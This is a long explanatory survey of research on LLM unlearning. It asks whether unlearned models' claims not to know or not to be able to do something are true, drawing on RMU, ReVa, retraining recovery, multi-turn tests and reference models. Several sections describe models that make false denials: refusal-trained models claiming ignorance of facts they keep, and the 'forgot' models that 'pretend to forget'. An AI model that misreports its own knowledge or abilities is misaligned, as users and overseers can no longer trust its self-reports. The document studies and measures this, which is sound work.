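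In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, Gu and colleagues covered eight methods, not including ReVa, and judged RMU the closest to honest unlearning. The RMU model reports poorly on the knowledge it has lost, but RMU ranked first because it does so little damage to the model's other abilities, which are the other half of their definition. The RMU model answered 1,597 general knowledge questions correctly, against 1,591 for the original model, and followed instructions 98.4 percent of the time. NPO and three other methods based on gradient ascent each left a model that answered 53 of the same questions correctly and followed no instructions.

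### Refusals that fail on a second question

Training on refusals considerably raises the values in the first column of the table. When Gu and colleagues further trained the RMU model to refuse questions about the removed biology, it refused 63.41 percent of them. After one follow-up question, the refusal rate fell to 26.17 percent, so the model dropped about three in five of its refusals. The researchers think such refusals come from a shallow link between certain question patterns and certain words.

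The wording of the trained refusals may account for some of the drop. The paper's example replies, such as "I cannot provide information" about the subject or a statement that the model is not able to discuss it, express a policy and don't claim ignorance. A model that has refused on policy grounds does not contradict itself if it then answers "no" when asked whether it is sure that it doesn't know. After RMU, that "no" would still be untrue for most of the questions, but the measure does not distinguish a change of stance from a refusal that was never about knowledge. The negative in the follow-up question might also confuse a model of this size.

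Refusal training without RMU is a clearer case of false self-report. After this training, the second model refused 15 percent of the questions, and only about a third of those refusals held. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice version was 70.7 percent, against 71.1 percent for the untouched model, so the training removed almost no knowledge. If a developer used this training on Keltvedt's twenty questions, the model might say that it had no information about her birthplace and then pick "Tromsø" from a list.

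### Choosing "I don't know" from a list

A multiple-choice test seems to avoid the problem of wording, but its results can mislead. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, E, which read "I don't know", and counted how often each model chose it. By this measure, the gradient-ascent methods ranked as the most honest, even though they had wrecked the model's general knowledge.

They then kept option E but changed its text from "I don't know" to "I like the weather in California." A model that had chosen E because it didn't know the answer should now stop choosing it, but the gradient-ascent models kept choosing it. After unlearning with NPO, the second model chose E 71.01 percent of the time when it read "I don't know" and 71.12 percent when it was the sentence about the weather.

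The next step was to shuffle the options, so that "I don't know" could appear in any of the five positions. NPO's rate fell to 19.24 percent on Zephyr-7B, and its rate for the weather sentence was 17.65 percent. Both are close to the 20 percent expected from a model that chooses by position. If it always picks the fifth option, it will appear to admit ignorance whenever "I don't know" is fifth, which is one time in five.

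The preference for E appears to come from how these methods make the right answer less likely. A model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training can therefore make the right answer less likely by lowering its score or by raising the scores of other tokens. Gu and colleagues found that, at the first token of each reply, the gradient-ascent models put very high scores on a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones. The models avoided the letters A to D, which left E.

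The paper's theoretical explanation of this collapse is weaker for NPO than for gradient ascent. The paper states that the NPO loss grows without limit as the right answer becomes unlikely, but under Zhang and colleagues' formula, the loss and its gradient both go to zero. The measured collapse is not in doubt, but in NPO it may be due to long training or poorly chosen settings.

In the shuffled test, the original model chose "I don't know" 9.87 percent of the time and the weather sentence 3.69 percent of the time. It didn't admit ignorance often, but it treated the two options differently. Both rates rose and moved closer together after RMU, to 18.32 and 15.51 percent, and after refusal training, to 22.36 and 19.61 percent. A model that has lost its knowledge of biology should still rule out a remark about Californian weather as the answer to a biology question. The RMU model picked that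 remark about one time in six, which suggests that it was barely using the content of the options on these questions. On this test, unlearning weakened what little self-knowledge the original model had shown.

The format of the question also affected answers more after unlearning. Across changes such as lower-case letters or a different line break, the rate of choosing "I don't know" had a standard deviation of 1.1 points for the original model, 12.1 for RMU, and 22.7 for RMU with refusal training. Answers that can change with formatting are hard to treat as reports of what the model knows.

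### How ReVa works

Gu and colleagues developed ReVa (refusal-vector alignment) to try to make a model that forgets and also says so. The method has four steps and starts with a model already unlearned with RMU or a similar method.

1. The developer writes twenty questions that nobody could answer. One asks how many neurons there are in the brain of a particular John Smith, born in Springfield, Illinois, on a given day in 1990. Strict instructions to admit uncertainty accompany each question.
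2. The RMU model reads each question. The developer records its hidden state at the last position before the reply begins. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, and each gives 4,096 numbers.
3. The developer averages these records over the twenty questions. The result is a direction $r$ for each layer, which is meant to capture the state of a model that is about to say it doesn't know.
4. Further training pulls the hidden states for the forget texts towards that direction.

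With $h_\theta^{(l)}(t;x)$ for the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $t$ in text $x$, and $L(x)$ for the number of positions, the forget loss is

$$L_{ReVa} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t\in x}\left\|h_\theta^{(l)}(t;x) - c\,r\right\|^2\right]$$

This is the RMU loss with the refusal direction in place of the random one. A strong retain loss on Wikipedia text protects everything else, and the training changes only one group of weights in the chosen layer. Layer 18 worked best, with the model refusing 61 percent of the questions. At layer 24 it refused 43 percent, and its refusals were less stable. This step took about six minutes on two graphics cards, whereas the refusal training took three and a half hours.

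Refusal targets predate ReVa. In *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), the developer finds the target with either harmful requests or 200 questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws. The choice matters for self-report because harmful requests lead the model to refuse on policy grounds, while questions about imaginary things lead it to admit ignorance. ReVa uses only questions about imaginary things, so it at least aims for an admission of ignorance, which is the right kind of response.

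### Self-knowledge or a better-placed refusal

With ReVa added, the RMU model refused 60.86 percent of the biology questions and stood by its refusal on 45.42 percent, about 1.7 times the figure for ordinary refusal training. Adding ReVa to BLUR produced even better results, and the model stood by almost every refusal. The RMU model with ReVa kept its general knowledge, answering 1,592 of the general questions correctly. It therefore refused mostly the questions it should have refused, although by the rough estimate above, an honest model would have refused about 93 percent of the biology questions.

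Some evidence supports calling this self-knowledge. The model was trained on plain biology texts but refused to answer questions, so it had not simply memorised question-answer pairs. The direction $r$ also comes from the model's own behaviour when it faces something it can't know.

The study also ran ReVa on the original model, without RMU, and the refusal rate stayed between 1.7 and 2.7 percent. This doesn't settle whether the refusals depend on the loss of knowledge, as they would have to in a true self-report, because the training apparently did very little to this model. Its accuracy on the biology questions stayed at 64.7 percent, and most of the other measures barely changed. A stronger push, or a direction taken from the original model instead, might have produced refusals with the knowledge still in place.

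When the RMU model with ReVa could choose "I don't know", it did so only 3.18 percent of the time, and it chose the weather sentence 3.50 percent of the time. (The paper's main table gives 7.18 percent for the first figure, which is still very low.) A model that knew it had lost its biology knowledge should choose "I don't know" when that option is available. Instead, this model guessed among the other four options and scored close to chance.

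The guesses were also inconsistent. After each multiple-choice answer, the testers showed the model its own choice, attributed it to "someone", and asked what the model believed. The original model gave the same answer 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 36.4 percent for the ReVa model. The ReVa model behaved as if it lacked the knowledge, but it didn't report lacking it.

The last result comes from longer conversations, in which Gu and colleagues put natural rewordings of the question to the ReVa model over five rounds. It refused 63.98 percent of the time in the first round, then 51.52, 41.20, 31.78 and 25.49 percent, losing about a fifth of its refusals each round. If the decline continued at that pace, the model would refuse fewer than one in ten questions by the tenth round. Gu and colleagues consider the decline slow and say they aim for short-term stability with ordinary users,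 which is a fair practical goal. But the decline is evidence that ReVa's refusals don't reflect self-knowledge. The model knows no more biology in the fifth round than in the first, so its refusal rate would stay the same if it depended on what the model knows.

ReVa therefore seems to have taught the model to refuse questions that sound like the removed subject, and to do so more firmly than ordinary refusal training does. A developer could test this more directly by teaching the ReVa model some of the removed facts again and then asking about them. If the model still refused, its refusals would depend on the subject of the question rather than on what the model knows. The study did not examine relearning, which the paper lists as a limitation.

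### Refusals that read well

Knowledge editing gives more natural refusals than most unlearning methods. Li and colleagues tried to make several versions of Llama-2-7B forget that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, then asked each version who wrote it. The version changed by gradient ascent with a retain loss gave a date and place of birth for Austen. One trained by preference optimization, with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, expressed pleasure at the user's interest and then named her. The version edited with AlphaEdit answered "204 years ago," and the one edited with WISE answered "I don't have an answer to that."

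When the researchers had the model draft a tailored refusal in advance, the edited models replied in full sentences that mentioned the novel. In one reply, the model described itself as just an AI without access to information about the author, which was "not within my knowledge base". Whether this claim about its own knowledge is true depends on how the editing method works. WISE stores its edits in a separate side memory, so the fact presumably remains in the main weights, which would make the claim false.

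The measurements show how poorly a refusal's wording can reflect whether the model has lost the fact. The table gives the overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers for forty facts, first for the original questions and then for reworded ones. Before any change to the model, the overlap was 0.82. The last column gives approximate trust ratings from twenty people on a scale from 1 to 5.

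| Method | Overlap, original wording | Overlap, reworded | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.30 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Preference optimization | 0.36 | 0.52 | 2.6 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 3 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 2 |

WISE earned the most trust, but rewording a question restored more than half of the original overlap. AlphaEdit hid the facts much better but earned less trust, probably because its replies were strange.

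The exact wording of the refusal used in training seems to matter little. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trains a model to answer "No idea", and the model forgot just as completely when it was trained to answer "Don't know that" instead. To see whether the refusals spread, the researchers asked 400 neighbouring questions that the model should still answer, each in ten wordings. The model never replied "No idea", but 3.4 percent of its replies were other refusals, which disclaimed knowledge it was supposed to keep. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for space missions to 9.0 percent for questions close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

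Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also learn to write a justification for not knowing. *R-TOFU* (2025) compared several ways of doing this, using the fictional writers in the TOFU test. The average score was 0.48 when the written reasoning contained a flat refusal, and 0.60 when it led by plausible steps to uncertainty. Asked where Keltvedt was born, a model trained the second way might go through what it associates with Norwegian crime writers, fail to place her, and conclude that it doesn't know. By the paper's measures, this is better unlearning. But the model learned to describe a failed search from its training examples, and would do so whether or not the birthplace was still in its weights. Readers will probably find this description more convincing than a bare "I don't know", though it is no better evidence that the model has lost the information.

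### Other models and other kinds of material

The results of Gu and colleagues, presented at a leading language-processing conference in July 2026, rest on one benchmark and on models with seven or eight billion weights. Hazardous biology is also an awkward subject, because a model may have learned to refuse such questions for safety reasons. Gu and colleagues asked only about knowledge. They did not ask the models whether they had been trained on the material or whether anyone had removed it, and they did not compare what the models said about their abilities with how they then performed on a task.

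*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) repeats part of the work on harmless material, using three models that take both images and text. The study used invented people with faces and biographies, and removed 5 percent of them from the models. A language model then scored the replies from 0 to 5 for how well they acknowledged that the information was unavailable. NPO scored between 0.14 and 0.18 on the three models, and plain gradient ascent between 0.16 and 1.10. These low scores agree with the biology results and extend them to new models and to a subject that gives no reason for caution. The study did not ask the models whether they were sure, so it replicates the pattern but not the earlier measures.

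The same study proposes a method that trains a model to forget a fact and, separately, to admit not knowing it. One part of the loss is NPO, applied only to the words that carry the fact, such as a person's name. The other part trains the model to imitate the replies of a teacher, a frozen copy of the original model instructed that the information is unavailable. The training blocks the removed name from the teacher's suggestions, because the teacher tends to complete a name when it sees the first half.

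Chen and colleagues then switched the parts off one at a time in a model with eight billion weights. They tested what the model still knew by making it choose among four answers, with no option to refuse.

| Version | Correct when it must choose (%) | Admission score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15.83 | 4.42 |
| Without the forgetting part | 50.00 | 4.10 |
| Without the admission part | 58.33 | 1.09 |

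The model in the middle row admits ignorance almost as well as the full version but still picks the right answer half the time, twice the rate of chance, so most of those admissions can't be true. A version that only steered the model's internal activity towards refusal did much the same, with 45.83 percent correct.

The last row fits less well with the paper's account, in which one part removes the knowledge and the other teaches the model what to say. With only the forgetting part, the model got 58.33 percent right, so it forgot less than it did with only the admission part. Neither part removed much alone, and it isn't clear why the two together did. The admission also may not extend far beyond questions like those in training. On a separate test set, the model trained with the full method still got 40 percent of multiple-choice questions right, down from about 61, and its open answers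 overlapped with the true ones nearly as much as the original model's had.

Standard forget scores would miss most of these differences. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) show this in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to a question and training strengthens those that earn the highest reward. They removed ten real-world subjects, one at a time, from models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and changed only the reward. One reward favoured replies without forbidden words, another also penalised refusals, and another favoured only refusals.

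In the model with three billion weights, the benchmark's forget score fell by 0.32, 0.22 and 0.26 under these rewards. Despite these fairly similar scores, the models responded differently to new questions. The model rewarded for refusing refused or avoided the subject every time in the median case, while the one penalized for refusing did so about a third of the time and leaked the removed information in 45 percent of its replies. A few of the smaller models satisfied the requirement not to refuse by making general remarks about AI policy, which the training program accepted but an independent judge classed as avoidance.

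Balbastre and colleagues designed a fourth reward for the kind of reply they prefer, in which the model discusses the wider topic and leaves out the removed details. Asked about Keltvedt's birthplace, for example, it might talk about crime fiction in Norway. With this reward, the median leak was at most about 3 percent at every model size. Such a reply contains no false claim about what the model knows, but a user still couldn't learn from it whether the model knows the birthplace.

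## Whether "I don't know" and "I can't" are true

A denial is false if the knowledge or skill is still in the model. Asking the model again is a poor check because it can repeat a false answer. Researchers have instead tried to recover the removed material and measured how much returned. Most of this work concerns facts, so it bears on "I don't know" much more than on "I can't".

### Training on some removed facts to see whether others return

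Training an unlearned model on Keltvedt's birthplace can't show whether the fact was still in its weights, because the training itself supplies the fact. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearned a set of these facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the rest. If accuracy on the withheld facts rises, the information must still have been in the weights, because the retraining did not include it.

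Their definition of removal is strict. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, for example whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the unlearned weights would look no different if the true answer had been the other year. "I don't know" is then true in the strongest sense, since no method could get the year out of the model.

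Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 with eight billion weights. One of their harmless sets paired major events of the twentieth century with their years. Another used general exam questions, divided so that the retraining and test questions never shared a subject. They retrained on 628 facts, tested on 157, and calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

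For facts the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88 percent with all three methods: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. So if the original model scored 80 percent, the unlearned one would score at least 70. These figures come from versions that had lost no more than 5 percent of their accuracy on retained material. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. On the set of years, the withheld years still came back even when RMU was strong enough to push retained accuracy down to 25 percent.

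The results were different for the random birth years of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model in a separate round of training. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so little of the knowledge remained. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added late are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. They tried only one dataset of this kind, but their explanation could also apply to the TOFU test, whose fictional authors are also added in late training. "I don't know" may be true more often of an invented author like Keltvedt than of a real novelist the model learned about in its original training.

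The researchers also checked their test on a model that they knew was hiding something. They trained only the first half of its layers on birthdays until it got 98 percent right. They then froze those layers and made the model unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35 percent, while accuracy on the others was still 82 percent. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays brought accuracy on the other hidden ones back to 83 percent. The test can therefore detect quite selective hiding. It could still miss a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model, so a low recovery rate supports a model's denial less strongly than a high rate counts against it.

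### How far out of reach a fact has to be

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the study, Roger concludes that current techniques are "much closer to refusal training than to information removal". One reader replied that the test might be too strict. Even if unlearning perfectly removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, it might leave a recognisable gap, and a little training on the subject might then let the model recover the rest. Roger answered that such a gap would give him little confidence, because a determined person, or the model itself, might use it to rebuild the content. The objection is also weaker for unrelated facts, since learning the year of one event does not help a model recover the deleted year of another.

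The exchange raises the question of what "know" should mean. If a fact returns only after the model is trained on hundreds of others, the model can't use it in a conversation, so "I don't know" fairly describes what it can tell a user. For Keltvedt the description is not fair, because anyone with the weights could still recover the information. People make a similar distinction when they say they can't recall a name but might recognise it. The denial is more plainly false if the answer comes back in ordinary conversation.

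### What returns in a conversation

Pan and Wang (2026) measured this for hazardous biology in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions the models answered correctly, first when asked a single question and then later in the conversation. In this part of the study, the conversation contained no information about the right answer.

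| Model | Single question | Later in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 66.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25.0 | 41.5 |
| Llama, NPO with retain loss | 25.4 | 52.8 |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Zephyr, original | 62.8 | 55.3 |
| Zephyr, NPO with retain loss | 25.5 | 36.6 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1 | 29.2 |

The Llama model changed by NPO regained about two thirds of what it had lost. If it had answered the first question with "I don't know", that answer would often have been false even in the everyday sense.

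The low first scores are partly misleading, though. On general knowledge questions, the original Llama model scored 57.4 percent, while the six versions changed by gradient ascent or NPO scored between 25 and 30. They had become bad at multiple-choice questions on every subject. Gu and colleagues found that models of this type tend to choose answers by position, which earns about 25 percent regardless of what knowledge the model retains. The later gains may therefore reflect a restored ability to answer questions, and much of the biology knowledge may never have been lost.

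RMU left general knowledge nearly intact, and its biology scores did not recover. Pan and Wang attribute this to rigid behaviour rather than deeper erasure. That fits the Llama version, which changed only 10 percent of its answers. The Zephyr version changed 38 percent, slightly more than the original model did, but did not improve, which looks more like guessing. An RMU model's "I don't know" may therefore be accurate about what it can tell a user in conversation, although Deeb and Roger's results on harmless facts suggest that the knowledge is still in the weights.

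In another part of the study, the unlearned models' accuracy rose by at most about ten points. The original Llama model gained up to 6.6 points under the same conditions, so not all of the unlearned models' gain came from recovering forgotten knowledge.

A rise in the score can also overstate recovery if the model's explanations don't support the right option. A 2026 analysis of six versions of Llama-3-8B, again unlearned on hazardous biology, examined both the models' choices and their written explanations. The original model scored 73.2 percent on the benchmark. RMU or a variant of it reduced two versions to 28.0 and 34.3 percent, and an attempt at recovery raised them to 53.9 and 57.9. In a sample of the questions on which the answer had changed, only 40 percent of the first model's explanations and 47 percent of the second's supported the right option. The others contradicted it, made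 no sense, or were unrelated to it.

For comparison, on questions the same two models had answered correctly throughout, only 63 and 60 percent of the explanations held up. Much of the incoherence therefore came from the unlearning and would have been there without any recovery. The samples were also small. Still, a model that picks the right letter and then argues for a different answer hasn't clearly recovered its knowledge, and a higher score alone would not prove that its earlier "I don't know" was false.

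### Facts that follow from other facts

A model may lose a fact and keep others that imply it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but kept the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

To measure this, Wei and colleagues chose 200 encyclopedic facts for each of two models with seven or eight billion weights, and unlearned them with five methods. They then asked each unlearned model about related facts, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the possible answers. From the probabilities of the three answers they calculated the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

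$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and about 1.58 when all three answers are equally likely. A related fact counted as known if the model chose "Yes" with an entropy of 1 or less. A stronger model then rated, from 0 to 5, how well the known facts supported the removed one.

One removed fact was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the fact's entropy from 0.25 to 1.13, so it no longer counted as known when tested with a direct question. But the model retained the related facts that the firm is known for its work with Brookfield Office Properties (entropy 0.51) and that this company owns Brookfield Place (0.44). The judge could infer the removed fact from these. Counting such related facts lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20 percent in most of the tests, and by over 30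 percent in more than half.

The model's denial may still be true in these cases, because the judge drew the inference and the unlearned model might never have done so. People often know two facts for years without connecting them, and we don't say that they knew the conclusion. The Toronto inference is also only a good guess, since an architect can be known for work with a company without having designed every building it owns. A retrained model would usually have kept the related facts too, so it could make the same guess. Such a model could accurately say "I have no record of that", but "I can't work that out" might not be accurate.

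Removing the related facts too can make a model's denials about the target more reliable, but it can also make many of its other statements less reliable. With one method, SCRUB, the Llama model reached an effectiveness of 0.66 out of 1 even with related facts counted, but it kept only 15 percent of the answers about neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same.

### Models trained to say "forgot"

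In the cases so far, someone had to search for the hidden knowledge. In the models Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) built for *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, the knowledge is certainly present. They wanted a company's model to answer employees but withhold the same facts from outsiders, so they trained their models to "forget" on request within a conversation. The request is a word between special markers, placed before the question. If the question is where the Eiffel Tower stands, the model should reply "forgot" when the marked word is "Paris", and "Paris" when the marked word is "Japan". The forget loss has the same form as in refusal training, with "forgot" as the substitute answer.

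On questions about real authors, the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model output "forgot" in 85 percent of the cases where it should have, and answered 80 percent of the others correctly. On questions about world facts, a subject outside its training, the figures were 92.3 and 42.7 percent. Plain instructions without any training scored zero on both measures, perhaps partly because the scoring accepted only the word "forgot" or the bare fact.

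"Forgot" is false here whatever happens inside the model. The weights are the same for both marked words, and with "Japan" they produce "Paris". The word also falsely implies that the model once knew the answer and has since lost it.

Takashiro and colleagues then looked at the layers with a tool called the logit lens. Normally only the last layer's hidden state turns into word probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the hidden state $h_l$ of any layer $l$:

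$$\text{logitlens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(\text{LN}(h_l)\,W_u)$$

Here LN is a rescaling step and $W_u$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into a score for each word. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" appeared as the likely next word shortly before the end of the prompt, whichever word the user had marked. "Forgot" became likely only at the end of the prompt and only in the last layer. The researchers conclude that the models "pretend to forget".

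The researchers' summary measure supports this less than their example does. It counts the layers in which the right answer is the top word. The averages ran from 0 to 0.42, which, as the formula is written, is less than one layer per question. The measure can also miss knowledge the model clearly still has. When the researchers trained only the last layer of the Llama model, the score was 0.00, even though this training doesn't change the earlier layers. They attributed this score to more aggressive forgetting, but it's more likely that the logit lens can't detect the answer in those layers. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a denial is true.

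### When a false denial would be a lie

A false denial is a lie only if the model represents the truth while denying it. A model that says "I don't know where the Eiffel Tower is" would therefore need some internal signal that it knows the location, in addition to the answer "Paris". The layer measurements concern only the answer. They don't establish that the model "pretends", because it could learn to say "forgot" whenever the marked word matches the answer it is about to give, without representing its own knowledge.

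Unaltered models seem to have such a signal, though a weak one. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer to a question, the probability that they knew it. The models did well, but their estimates were less reliable on new kinds of task. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, examines decisions instead of self-reports. In its main game, the model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and it does best by passing exactly the questions it would get wrong. Eight of eleven models improved their team's score by more than chance on multiple-choice reasoning questions, but only two did so on short factual questions.

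Some models passed on too many questions or too few, which hides any knowledge they have of which ones they can answer. The researchers therefore also calculated the correlation between each model's decision to answer or pass and whether it had answered the same question correctly beforehand. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect self-knowledge and 0 would mean none. The highest was 0.32, and surface features such as question length may account for part of that.

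Neither study used unlearned models. To show that an unlearned model lies, a researcher would have to find its signal for "I know this", show that the signal is active during a denial, and then change the signal to see whether the denial changes. Without that evidence, these denials should be called false rather than lies.

### How well unaltered models predict what they can do

"I can't" is harder to check than "I don't know". Deeb and Roger point out that their test doesn't extend to abilities such as coding, because it is hard to make two sets of coding tasks where practice on one doesn't help with the other. Roger suggests in his post that skills rest on pieces of information, such as Python syntax, which developers could remove like other facts. One reader doubted this, since models seem to store memorised facts and learned skills differently. A tester therefore has to ask the model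 whether it can do a task and then have it try.

Models often misjudge their own abilities even before unlearning, and a test after unlearning has to allow for that. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could still tell easier tasks from harder ones to some extent, in that a task the model solved had a better than even chance of having received a higher estimate than one it failed. Newer and larger models were not generally better at telling them apart, although the Claude models improved from one version to the next.

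Experience helped only some of the models. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine work contracts in a row, with tasks chosen so that the model could do half of them. Each contract paid a dollar for success and charged a dollar for failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half of the contracts and made a growing profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned roughly nothing. Both models' decisions were reasonable given the probabilities they had stated, which suggests that these self-reports are connected to what models do.

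On 499 software repairs, the models gave a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in that experiment, became much less overconfident. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may be more or less overconfident.

If these results hold for unlearned models, those models will usually err by saying "I can" when they can't. Suppose a model expects to solve 80 of 100 tasks and solves 50. After unlearning, it still expects to solve 80 but solves only 20. Its overestimate has grown from 30 tasks to 60, so unlearning accounts for half of it. A false "I can't" is less expected, because models tend to overestimate themselves. If an unlearned model says it can't do tasks that it then completes, the likely cause is training on refusals.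 Gu and colleagues measured how unstable such refusals are under a follow-up question, but only for questions about knowledge.

### Removing the skill of using a tool

Many models now work as agents, meaning they can call other programs, such as a search engine or a calendar. Cheng and Amiri's *Tool unlearning for tool-augmented LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper cited in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), is about removing tools from such models. Tool skills would suit a test of "I can't", because a call to a calendar either creates the appointment or doesn't. Before and after unlearning, the tester could ask the model which tools it can use, then give it tasks that need them. One of the trials should include the tool's manual, because a model that has lost the format of the calls might relearn it from a page of instructions. "I can't use the calendar" would then be true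 only when the model doesn't have the manual.

Tools can also make a true denial false without any change to the weights. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) describes models that fail to recall a removed answer without tools but recover it with them. Asked for Keltvedt's birthplace, such a model could truthfully say "I don't know", but "I can't tell you" would be false if it could look her up. The paper's remedy is a second round of training, in simulated settings with tools, that discourages the model from looking up removed facts but keeps its normal use of tools. A model trained this way could still search, so the accurate answer would be "I won't look that up".

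## Models that never had the data

An unlearned model that gives Bergen as Keltvedt's birthplace may have been damaged by unlearning, or it may be doing what any model does with an unfamiliar name. Comparing it with the original model can't settle this, because the original was trained on the answer. It has to be compared with a model that never had the material. That model's answers show how often models of its kind reply that they don't know, and how often they make something up, without any unlearning.

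### The reference models in TOFU

Maini and colleagues needed little compute to build models that had never seen the data, because no real text mentions their invented authors. They took the base models from the main experiment, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, and trained them further on 180, 190 or 198 of the 200 authors. The model trained on 180 authors serves as the reference for unlearning the other 20. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) builds its "ideal model" in the same way, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still scores unlearning against a model of this type.

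The score rests on a quantity called the truth ratio. For each question $q$ about a missing author, GPT-4 supplied a reworded version $\tilde a$ of the right answer and five wrong answers $\hat a_i$ in the same style. With $|a|$ for the number of tokens in an answer,

$$R_{truth} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i|q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents keep short answers from scoring higher just because they are short. If a model gives the Tromsø answer a length-adjusted probability of 0.8 and the wrong answers an average of 0.2, the ratio is 0.25. A model that has never read about Keltvedt should give all six answers about the same length-adjusted probability, so its ratio should be near 1.

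Maini and colleagues compute these ratios for both the unlearned model and the reference, using every question about the missing authors. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and its p-value is the score. A high value means the test can't distinguish the models. The result depends heavily on the number of questions. At the usual 5 percent threshold, the largest gap that passes is about 0.30 with two missing authors (40 questions) but only about 0.10 with twenty (400 questions), so a gap of 0.2 would pass only in the first case. *Revisiting the Past* reports the score only in an appendix, because it proved highly sensitive and often very low.

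The TOFU paper compares its reference models, each trained on some of 200 authors, with the base model, which had read about none of them. On the authors left out of the references' training, the p-values were 0.003, 0.03 and 0.17 for the references trained on 180, 190 and 198 authors. The paper treats the models as indistinguishable, but the first two values are below the usual threshold. In those two cases, the reference and base models probably answered differently, even though neither had read about the authors in the questions. Most likely the reference had learned from the other authors how such answers tend to go. A model's guesses about Keltvedt therefore depend on what it knows about other novelists, and there is no single pattern of replies for models that know nothing about her.

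Maini and colleagues don't report whether the reference models decline questions about the missing authors or invent answers. The truth ratio can't show this either, because it is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to answers GPT-4 wrote, not from the model's own replies. The models probably invent answers. The reference model for twenty missing authors was trained on 3,600 questions about other authors, and GPT-4 was instructed to write detailed, self-contained answers, so little in its training would have taught the model to decline. A researcher could check this in an afternoon by asking the reference models the forget questions and counting the refusals.

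### A reference that lacks only the falsehoods

In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) use a different kind of reference, a clean Llama-3 model with eight billion weights that can already answer many questions about the fifty famous people in the test. They trained a copy on 3,000 passages containing false claims about these people, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, and then tried to make it unlearn the passages. Unlearning succeeds if the copy returns to the clean model's answers, so the right answer about Mandela's birthplace is "South Africa", and "I don't know" counts as a failure.

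The clean model answered 65.8 percent of 1,051 questions correctly. Corruption lowered this to 45.7 percent in one version of the experiment. Gradient ascent lowered it further, to 35.3 percent, while NPO raised it to 63.4 percent. The table covers the questions that the clean model got right and the corrupted model got wrong. The KL method pushes the model's predictions on the false passages away from those of the corrupted model.

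| Method | Right answer returned (%) | New wrong answer (%) | False answer kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4 | 20.2 | 6.4 |
| KL | 39.2 | 49.7 | 11.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3 | 66.3 | 12.4 |

After gradient ascent, two thirds of the answers were neither the truth nor the planted falsehood. The clean model answered the same questions correctly, so unlearning caused these errors.

NPO succeeds here, but in tests on invented authors it leaves fluent answers with the wrong names. The difference is probably that here the model had learned an older answer. When NPO makes "United States" unlikely, the older, correct answer becomes the most likely again. For an invented author there is no older answer, so a guess replaces the removed one. Consistent with this explanation, recovery was more common for the kinds of fact the clean model had learned well, such as citizenship, than for causes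 of death or awards.

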